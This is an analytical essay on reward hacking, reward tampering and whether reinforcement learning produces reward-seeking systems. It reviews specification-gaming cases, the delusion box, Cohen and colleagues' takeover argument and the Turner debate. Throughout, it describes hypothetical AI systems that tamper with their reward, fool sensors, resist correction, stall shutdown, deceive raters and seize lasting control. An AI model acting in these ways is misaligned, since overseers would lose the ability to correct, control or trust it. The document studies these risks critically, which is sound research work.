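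In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues see both as cases of value treated as reward, because the learned reward was high when the agent was close to scoring real points. Both conditions from their example seem to hold for the ladder, since the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely but can complete the level only once. The agent also sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which they attribute to a separate fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

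The cause was probably not the one in Theorem 2, though. Most labels in the study came from a program that compared the points scored in each clip and ignored what might happen afterwards. The frozen reward models appear to have been trained on these simulated labels, since they came from the best of several runs and only the experiments with simulated labels had more than one run. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the problem to imprecise timing. A clip in which the player gets the key also shows the approach to it, and the comparison only constrains the clip's total reward, so the reward model can give some of the credit to the approach. Some runs also used automatic labels that preferred an expert's clips to an untrained agent's, regardless of points, which may have had a similar effect.

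The runs with human labels are better evidence that people mix means with ends. Ibarz and colleagues told their raters to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the raters still tried to encourage promising behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, although deaths don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This produced "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

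Ibarz and colleagues found lasting specification gaming only when the reward model was frozen. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, raters could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. This worked in games where an exploit was easy to see and did no harm.

Hand-written rewards can have the same fault. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets acted as a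 shaping reward that was not potential-based, which changed the best policy. Targets normally have value because a boat that hits them is on its way to the finish, but here the game kept giving points for them after the boat had stopped making progress.

The bicycle that rode in circles had a similar reward. Slides from the University of Toronto give a simplified version in which every step loses the agent 1 point and a step in the right direction also earns 3. Because this reward includes a bonus for gains in value but no matching penalty for losses, a step forward and a step back earn 1 point in total, and the agent can collect points forever without reaching the goal.

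### What the theorems leave open

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem for future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorems assume a policy that maximises the proxy exactly over an endless run. A chatbot that gives one answer and stops has no intermediate state to stay in, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. The danger is more plausible for systems that work on long tasks and can earn credit for the same step repeatedly.

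Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of this problem. In a common treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients practice resisting a compulsion, such as checking a lock, first for a minute and then for longer periods. Suppose developers train an AI therapist with a reward learned from comparisons of professional transcripts. The reward may be high whenever a patient resists for a short time, because this is a sign of progress in the transcripts. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the policy that earns the most reward might be to repeat the easy exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect that a responsible company would notice and correct this, but they worry that another such fault could replace it.

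Their last example is an AI system that people want to shut itself down. Steps towards shutdown then have value, and a proxy that conflates reward and value gives some reward for each of them. The system could get more reward by repeating those steps and never finishing. This is possible in principle, but no experiment supports it, and it requires steps that the system can repeat without shutting down. The system gains nothing by delaying if the last step is a command that takes effect immediately, or if each preparatory step is rewarded only once. Knox and colleagues' grid-world policies that avoided ending a run aren't evidence for it either, since the end of a run there is just another outcome in the task.

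Marklund and colleagues contrast this with the usual worry that a system will avoid shutdown because staying on helps it reach other goals. They say the system in their example treats self-preservation "as an end in itself". But the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, not staying on, and the system has to stay on to keep collecting that reward. So self-preservation is still a means, and the end is a reward that people attached to the wrong thing.

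## Would a machine built to maximise its reward signal seize control of that signal?

The systems in these examples collect reward for the wrong things, but they don't alter the mechanism that computes the reward. A more capable system might do so, which is called reward tampering. People often argue that it would, because the system maximises reward and would get the most by seizing the signal. This argument is strongest for agents that choose each action by predicting the reward it will bring, because they are built to maximise reward. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question. Even for these agents, the conclusion depends on what they predict and how they score it.

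### Three designs and one choice

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. It can do its task, which brings a reward of 0.8 per step, or it can rewrite its reward program to output 1 at every step and leave the task undone. Its choice depends on its design:

- A signal maximiser predicts the signal it will receive. Tampering gives 10 and working gives 8, so it tampers.
- A current-reward agent predicts what will happen and scores it with the reward function it has now. If it tampers, no work gets done, so tampering scores 0 and working scores 8.
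- A state-utility agent has a utility function over states of the world, such as how much of the task is complete. It also works, and the signal plays no part in its choice.

In symbols, let $\Theta_t$ stand for the reward program in place at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives to state $S_t$. At step $k$, the signal maximiser and the current-reward agent maximise the expected values of

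$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The second sum is also a utility function over states, so a current-reward agent and a state-utility agent can make the same choice at step $k$. They differ after someone changes the reward program, because the current-reward agent adopts the new program.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that these agents will often work against people. Dewey considered agents that instead maximise a utility function over their history of actions and observations, but acknowledged that any agent can be described this way. A signal maximiser's utility function, for instance, is the total reward it observes. Replacing the word "reward" with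 "utility" therefore doesn't prevent tampering unless the function also scores something other than the signal. Dewey proposed a value learner, an agent that is unsure which utility function is right and weighs the candidates using what its designers have defined as evidence.

Later writers applied the point about reward more widely. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes maximum expected reward as the only goal of "today's reinforcement learning agents", and cites Dewey on the danger that they will hijack their reward functions. This is true of a machine that maximises its reward signal, but not necessarily of a policy trained on reward.

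### Replacing the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the designs with a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. A signal maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

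A current-reward agent's behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later choices. One version foresees that a corrected reward function would make it gather diamonds, which its present one doesn't reward, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later choices, though it may not. This version has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Judging future outcomes by the present reward function removes the incentive to inflate the signal, but it can create an incentive to resist correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

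Even the version that accepts correction is safe only under certain conditions. One is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's true wishes as unknown and learn about them from the user, much like Dewey's value learner. Such an agent has an incentive to seek better evidence, which is usually good, but it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. It also relies on the designers' assumptions about how the user's instructions reflect the user's wishes. The agent can't check those assumptions against experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the assumptions are wrong, it may ignore a valid correction.

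### Fooling the sensors

A reward function needs information about the world, and an agent can corrupt that information too. Suppose the reward program in the first example measures progress from camera images. The agent could put a picture of finished work in front of the camera, and the program would give it a reward of 1 per step. The table shows the totals over ten steps, with the utility of states scaled to match the reward for real work.

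| What the agent scores | Do the task | Rewrite the reward program | Put up the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal it will receive | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted camera images, using the present reward function | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted states of the world | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A current-reward agent that scores images won't rewrite the program, but it will put up the picture.

Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Their reinforcement learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If the agent expects a reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will do this once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box's existence, if not sooner. With $\bar r = 0.8$, that threshold is about 83%.

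The goal-seeking agent in "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" has a utility function instead of a reward signal. It still uses the delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations, because its goal is to observe certain things. Its utility halves with each step of delay. If it could fake success in one step but real success took five, it would use the box once it thought there was more than a 1 in 16 chance that the box existed. The important distinction here is whether the utility function scores observations or states of the world.

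Ring and Orseau found that an agent that tries to predict its observations would also use the box, to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, since the box provides no new information about the world. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But such an agent would do a task only for the information it gained, and people usually want tasks done for other reasons.

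"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) also considers an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case where the only replacement program earns no reward, the best policy for the reinforcement learning agent is the same as for an agent that only wants to survive. The reinforcement learning agent can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about threats. So we can't assume that a machine that seizes its reward would become as helpless as an addict.

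One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has put up a picture of the finished work still believes the work is unfinished, so the picture earns it no reward. However, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and an updated model represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour after the update.

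The beliefs also have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges this, but points out that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than tampering, such as shooting itself with a pistol it mistook for a hair dryer. Sometimes no evidence can correct a belief. If two states have different rewards and no experiment can tell them apart, the agent may never learn which policy is best. By contrast, a robot in an example from *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier, but it can find out by experiment.

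None of these remedies makes the reward function correct. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out that a planner using a learned reward model will search for situations where the model wrongly predicts high reward. This is over-optimisation again, and it can happen without any tampering.

### What is the signal evidence of?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers agents that must infer their goal from what they observe. In its main example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's whole history fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees.

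The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. But no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts, because the agent learns about its reward only through the signal.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions behind the conclusion:

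1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks it would need this ability to succeed at a series of unfamiliar video games.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but expects that ordinary progress would produce agents that satisfy it.
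3. It doesn't start out far more confident in the hypothesis its designers intend than in the one about the signal. This probably fails for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games.
4. Experiments are cheap. This can fail for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. The agent's possible actions include some way to take lasting control, and it is likely to find one.
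6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible.

A calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose working still brings 0.8 per step, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability $p$. A test takes one step and brings 1 if that hypothesis is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it is right, the agent can keep the paper up and get 1 at every later step. If not, it goes back to work. With $n$ steps left, testing is worthwhile when

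$$pn + 0.8(1-p)(n-1) > 0.8n, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{4(1-p)}{p}$$

If $p$ is one half, the agent should test when it has more than four steps left. If $p$ is one in a million, it needs about four million steps left.

With the last two assumptions, a faked reward leads to catastrophe. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people, which would leave none for humans to live on. Cohen says in the interview that quietly changing a memory cell wouldn't be enough, because people could notice and turn the agent off.

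### How the press reported the paper

The paper's conclusion depends on all these assumptions. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, left them out of its headline, which Slashdot repeated as *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. Motherboard's article also described generative adversarial networks as background, although the paper is about reinforcement learning agents, a different kind of system. BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* kept the word "likely" but left the conditions out of the headline, although the article quoted Cohen's phrase "Under the conditions we have identified". Futurism's *We're Doomed* also mentioned conditions only below the headline. Even the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* mentioned only two of the assumptions.

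DeepMind objected to a different part of the coverage. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, the company said that Hutter had contributed only as a university professor and that the paper listed DeepMind by mistake. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard's policy was to correct headlines only for factual errors.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

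For language models trained by policy gradients, the assumptions about knowledge are the easiest to accept. Current models can form sensible hypotheses about how a test suite or a reward model will score them, as assumption 1 requires. A model that has information about computers and graders can also easily represent the idea that reward is whatever the grader outputs, so assumption 3 is plausible for any model that reasons about the source of its reward.

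Assumption 2 is much less certain. Policy-gradient training doesn't build in a planner that predicts reward. If a model accidentally tampered with its reward signal during training and got a high reward, the algorithm would reinforce the tampering even if the model had no concept of reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) warns against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from results about ideal ones. It also says that some of its remedies need access to an agent's explicit model of its environment, which a language model doesn't normally provide.

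Assumption 4 fails in standard chatbot training if the model's goal covers only the current run. The run ends after one answer, so $n$ in the calculation above would be 1. The assumption is more plausible for long tasks with many scored steps. After release, there is usually no reward signal for the model to experiment on.

Whether assumption 5 holds depends on what people connect the model to. A model with access to code, accounts and the internet has far more options than one that only answers questions. Assumption 6 is about the system's capability, so it could hold for a future language model regardless of how it was trained.

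### Objections and safer designs

On the Hear This Idea podcast, the interviewers asked Cohen about an objection from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, that reward selects policies without becoming their goal. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to treat some observation, such as a game's score, as evidence of its goal, and can interfere with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that keep learning their goals from such a signal, but a released chatbot may simply follow its instructions. Cohen adds that a system could hardly maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. This argument assumes that the system would also get more reward than people where tampering is possible, which doesn't follow from high scores on ordinary tasks.

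Another objection is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people don't pursue it as their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. A training algorithm with a model of the world could also test a policy in hypothetical situations, as if evolution had prepared humans for sperm banks before they existed. This is a reason to expect fewer such mismatches in future systems, but only if developers use algorithms of that kind.

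Cohen also doubts that other advanced AI systems could guard against the agent, because the agent could offer them maximum reward forever if they let it take over. But this offer would tempt only guards that want long-term reward. A guard that cared only about its next few rewards would have little reason to accept.

Cohen suggests such short-sighted agents, among other options, but would most like developers to use systems that only imitate people. A compromise is quantilisation, in which a system imitates a person but picks from, say, the best one-in-a-trillion of the things that person might do. Cohen warns that this fails if the imitation is too uncertain. If the system gives a one-in-a-million chance to something no human would do, it could easily end up doing it.

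Cohen has also worked on pessimistic agents, which judge each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts. Such agents would avoid a takeover because some plausible model would predict that it goes badly. Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes independently developed a practical version called RAMBO, which trains a policy to raise expected reward while a model of the environment learns to lower that reward without contradicting past data. Cohen thinks a larger version might be both safe and superhuman. But Rigter and his colleagues tested RAMBO on learning from fixed sets of recorded data, where an agent cannot tamper with its reward.

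## Does training on reward produce a system that pursues reward?

The agents that Cohen describes predict reward and plan to get more of it. Chatbot developers instead take a network that already produces text and adjust it, typically with policy gradients. This family of algorithms includes REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later variation that became OpenAI's standard method. Deriving the update these algorithms make helps show whether such training produces a system that pursues reward.

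### Deriving the update

Let $\tau$ be a complete run, $G(\tau)$ its return, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of that run when the policy has parameters $\theta$. The expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

Training tries to raise $J$ by moving $\theta$ along its gradient. Changing the parameters changes how likely a run is, but not the return it earns, so only $P_\theta$ needs differentiating. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

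$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The last step works because the probability of a run is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't contain $\theta$. The algorithm therefore needs no model of the environment. It runs the policy, adds up the rewards, and makes the actions in each run more or less likely in proportion to the return.

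We can also subtract a constant $b$ from the return without changing the expected update, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the two-state problem from the start, moving from A has a return of 8 and leaving has a return of 0. Suppose the policy has one parameter $\theta$ and moves with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log probability is then $1-p$ for moving and $-p$ for leaving. The table shows the change in $\theta$ at $p = 1/2$, before scaling by the step size. A positive change makes moving more likely.

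| Subtracted from the return | Change after a run that moves | Change after a run that leaves | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 10 | −1 | +5 | +2 |

When we subtract 10, a run that takes the best action makes that action slightly less likely. The average update is still right because a run that leaves lowers the probability of leaving by much more. So whether a run counts as "rewarded" or "punished" depends on a constant that the programmer is free to choose. Subtracting 4, the average return, gives the advantage and removes the random variation between runs, which is why developers use something close to it. This freedom applies to the return from a given state, not to each reward. Subtracting 10 from every reward would penalise longer runs and make leaving the better choice.

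Reward affects training but doesn't appear in the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, so a policy can earn the highest possible return without representing reward. The definition of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't imply that a system trained on reward must pursue reward.

The equation doesn't rule out a trained system that pursues reward. It contains the probabilities of actions but places no limit on how the network arrives at them. If a network chose a good action by predicting what the grader would reward, the update would tend to strengthen that way of choosing. Suppose one robot tidies a room because it aims for a tidy room, another does so because it aims for a high score, and they act identically in every training situation. Their expected returns are equal, so we can't use them to tell which robot we have.

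### How the argument developed

Eric Drexler made this point in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which objects to treating reward as the agent's utility function because the training system and the agent it produces are different things. Reward gives the training system information and direction. A shaping reward, for example, gives a bonus for approaching a goal, but the bonus doesn't measure how valuable the goal is. Drexler also noted that developers keep revising their training systems, including the rewards, so we shouldn't picture a single training run whose reward has to be right the first time.

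In the same year, Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* distinguished between being optimised and optimising. A bottle cap is highly optimised for its purpose but doesn't optimise for anything. Mikulik imagines training an agent to find the exits of mazes where the exit door is always red, then putting it in mazes with blue exits and red objects scattered around. The same training reward could have produced an agent that goes to the exits, whose learned objective seems to be reaching doors, or one that goes to the red objects, whose objective seems to be reaching red things.

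Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) made the argument much better known. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing its task without reward. In its main example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, which is mostly about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button, given that doing so would only make it press more often in future and training has never strengthened a desire for that.

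Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest return, but they assume that it tries everything often enough. Turner points out that if they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Real learners leave most things untried, and the policy gradient on average does little to reinforce actions they rarely try. In the two-state problem, the expected update is $8p(1-p)$, which is 2 when the policy moves half the time but only 0.008 when it moves once in a thousand runs. Similarly, if a robot never presses its button, training does not directly make it more likely to do so.

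The essay also argues that an intelligent robot that already cared about trash would leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about. A footnote credits Quintin Pope with a less comforting suggestion, that the robot would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values against its wishes. The robot would then be gaining power rather than seeking reward, but the trainer would lose control of the button in either case.

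In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient algorithms that don't use a model of the environment. The essay's other main claim, that reward doesn't express how good outcomes are and so is "not an optimization target at all", goes too far. Shaping shows that a single reward need not measure how good a step is, but the derivation began with expected return, which ranks policies, and the multiplier in the update came from differentiating it. "Reward scales the updates" and "training climbs towards higher expected return" describe the two sides of the same equation.

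Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates the argument in terms of dogs. People often compare reinforcement learning to giving a dog biscuits for sitting, where the dog likes biscuits and learns how to get more. Ringer instead compares it to telling 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the others. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. Ringer argues that we should think of reinforcement learning as selection, not incentivisation.

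Ringer's selection picture makes some results less puzzling. In experiments with the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved it, the agent still went right. On the selection picture, training could have produced either "go to the coin" or "go right", because the two had always earned the same reward. On the biscuit picture, the agent seems to have wanted the coin and then changed its mind.

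Ringer also rewrites the common argument that models want reward, can get more of it by fooling people, and will therefore become deceptive. We can drop the first step, because raters sometimes approve of answers they would reject if they knew more, and training then makes such answers more common, whatever the model wants. Training could also produce a system whose internal goal closely tracks the raters' scores and which deceives them deliberately. Both dangers remain in the rewritten argument, but deliberate deception now depends on training having produced a particular kind of goal.

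The breeding analogy is also flawed, because policy gradients adjust a single network rather than selecting from a population, and that network can learn as much from a bad run as from a good one.

### Who had made the mistake?

Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025) says that prominent thinkers in 2022 seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward optimisers by definition, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" as an example. That list, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts as *AGI Ruin*, doesn't support this. Item 16 denies that training hard on a loss function creates a system that goes on pursuing that loss, and uses the same evolutionary example as Turner: "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness".

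The passages about reward come later and are mostly conditional. According to item 18, a reward signal from people isn't a reliable sign of good behaviour, since a system could get high reward by deceiving or replacing them. The item adds that this would be lethal "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", a claim about what would happen if training did produce a reward optimiser. Item 20 likewise describes what would follow "if you perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what human rewards refer to.

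Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky writes that the current approach, if it works at all, can only align systems to known functions of their sense data and rewards, and that maximising any of these would be fatal. Turner replies that nobody needs a reward that is safe to maximise, because reward is meant to shape the system, not to specify its goal. A designer could reward a robot for what a camera shows and end up with a robot that cares about the trash itself. Yudkowsky accepts that a system might end up with goals about things in the world, but only by accident. So the two disagree about how well developers can steer what a system learns, not about the definition of reinforcement learning.

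The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the alleged mistake. Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) quotes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as saying that reinforcement learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". This is false as a general description of policy gradients. One reader defended Bostrom by pointing out that the book discusses programs that learn an evaluation function, such as one that learns to judge backgammon positions, and not REINFORCE. That makes the passage more reasonable, since these programs do choose moves by estimated value. But searching for winning backgammon positions doesn't mean searching for ways to change the number in the program's reward register.

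The evidence that Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, made this mistake is Turner's account of a talk. In a later comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says that one of Bengio's slides contained the mistake and that Bengio, in an exchange with the audience, was incredulous that anyone disagreed. Another reader suggested that Bengio had only meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is true. Turner replied that Bengio was clearly talking about trained policies, but that Bengio later seemed to back down. According to Turner, the next slide cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues on agents that interfere with their reward. If Bengio was relying on that paper, his claim depended on its assumptions, which one can dispute one by one, rather than being true by definition.

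### Can a system pursue something it never receives?

Ringer thinks it should be obvious that a learned goal will not be "get more reward", because the model never sees the reward. Mikulik argued similarly that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". If this argument were right, it would rule out reward-seeking in any ordinary policy.

A system can pursue something it never receives. A student can write what an examiner wants to read without ever seeing the mark, and people save money for grandchildren who aren't born yet. To pursue something, a system needs some way to represent it and to predict which actions lead to it. A language model that has read about graders and can see a file of tests has both.

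Some systems do receive their rewards as input, as in the slot-machine problem, where the state includes past rewards. A reader of Mikulik's essay wondered what would happen if researchers showed an agent its reward during training. The reader compared this to a small light in the corner of people's vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number of their descendants. The light would help people judge their plans, but they might also start to want the light itself, and only later discover what it measured.

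*Reward button alignment* (2025) proposes to create such a desire on purpose. The trainer would give the system a video feed of the reward button, so that the sight of someone pressing it reliably comes just before the reward. The learning algorithm should then make that sight attractive to the system. The trainer would also wait until the system understands the world fairly well, and would build a record of pressing the button when promised. This is only a plan, but it shows how easily a designer could remove the barrier that Mikulik and Ringer rely on.

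Turner's robot story relied on a related assumption, that a system hasn't yet learned about reward early in training. Turner argued that training would have to strengthen reward-seeking at that stage for it to become the system's main goal. In the 2025 follow-up, Turner withdraws this argument for language models, because they learn about reward from pretraining text. They may already be thinking about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner adds that a developer could instruct a model to prioritise reward, and that models may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs pursue it.

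Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. The definitional point doesn't depend on this prediction, because we can know that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed without knowing how likely it is.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking anyway

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments on Turner's essay. He agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first approach. Gradient descent would favour neither if reward matched task completion perfectly, but Christiano called this an extremely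 strong condition.

Suppose the trash robot faces 100 rooms. In 95 of them, the only way to get reward is to put the trash in the bin. In the other 5, the robot has no time to reach the bin, but the trainer can't see behind the sofa and will reward it for pushing the trash there.

| Policy | Rooms in which it earns reward |
|---|---|
| Always tries to use the bin | 95 |
| Does whatever it predicts the trainer will reward | 100 |
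| Uses the bin, but pushes trash behind the sofa when time is short | 100 |

Christiano is right that training favours the reward-seeking policy over the one devoted to the task. But the policy with one bad habit does just as well, and it doesn't need to think about the trainer. The more varied the trainer's errors, the more separate habits the robot would need, and the better the alternative of a single general rule about what trainers reward would be. So the argument is stronger for a model trained on thousands of different tasks with imperfect graders than for a robot in a few rooms.

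Turner anticipated part of this objection in the 2022 essay, where he responds to the question of why a young system wouldn't start thinking about reward by asking why a robot that works in a blue room wouldn't start thinking about blue walls. Both accompany success during training. However, although a developer can separate success from blue walls by using other rooms, no such change can separate it from reward, because success in training means getting reward. Turner concedes that if a system learns many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them might strengthen its thinking about reward, while only the task itself strengthens the skills specific to it. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

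The order in which a system learns things may matter too. Another commenter suggested that after the first few successes, when reward and task completion still occur together, a system might come to pursue either or both, and that it is hard to predict which. A system that came to pursue the task and then became aware of its situation might try to keep that goal. We can't predict whether this will happen from expected return, because it compares finished policies and doesn't depend on how training produced them.

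A reviewer of the essay objected that none of this should reassure anyone. If the policy with the highest reward is dangerous, the reviewer argued, it makes little sense to rely on training failing to find it, just as engineers wouldn't rely on errors missing from their equations to get a rocket to the moon. One reply was that errors can cancel, so a system that fails to learn a bad reward may turn out better than one that learns it exactly. But developers could only count on this if they knew in which direction training would err, and at present they mostly don't.

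The writer Gwern objected that Turner's essay is about a narrow class of algorithms and sets aside planning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations and evaluating positions with a neural network. Turner doubted that such a program optimises reward, since it might pursue something that went with reward in training, like capturing pieces. Gwern answered that with enough search, the final results of games correct any error in the network's estimates. Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends only on winning, not the margin.

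Gwern seems right about winning and capturing, at least when the program can search far enough. But the search evaluates simulated games by the rules of Go, and no move in those games alters the computer's memory. In the terms of the previous section, AlphaZero scores predicted states rather than the reward signal. It pursues what its reward function describes, so it isn't a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

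Gwern's other point, which matters more for language models, is that "model-free" describes the training algorithm. A simple training algorithm can produce a network that plans or learns in complicated ways, just as evolution, a crude process, produced animals that plan. So we can't infer from the use of PPO, which is model-free, that the trained network doesn't plan or that its plans never concern reward.

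### How much of the dispute is about words?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disliked the title of Turner's essay because it implies that there is only one optimisation target. Ngo distinguishes the target of the algorithm from the target of the policy, and avoids the phrase "the RL agent's target" because it could mean either. Without that distinction, a critic may accuse people of an error they haven't made. For example, biologists who say that evolution optimises for genetic fitness aren't claiming that people do. Turner accepted part of this and admitted misreading a passage in *Reward is enough*, whose thesis doesn't require the resulting system to aim at reward.

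Ngo also questioned the line between wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it as a means, a line that is hard to draw in people. Turner agreed that capable policies will think about reward. Ngo argued that if reward becomes an important means for them, we have some reason to think it could also become an end, unless the two kinds of desire arise in very different ways.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 report on which Mikulik's essay was based, already contained the essay's main idea, according to one of the report's co-authors. The report uses "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and "base objective" for the reward or loss used in training. Turner denied that reward is any kind of objective. The co-author replied that "objective" has no settled meaning, so they disagreed only about the word, not about mathematics or the world.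 The co-author added that everyone involved understood that training reinforces computations, and that the report's account of deception made no sense without that.

This seems right about the word "objective", but it doesn't answer Turner's complaint that people who called the point obvious then reasoned as if they had forgotten it. The co-author suggested a different explanation, in which someone fails to understand an idea from one text, works it out alone, writes it up, and then thinks the earlier text didn't contain it. Turner later reread Mikulik's essay and was pleasantly surprised by how well it treated the matter.

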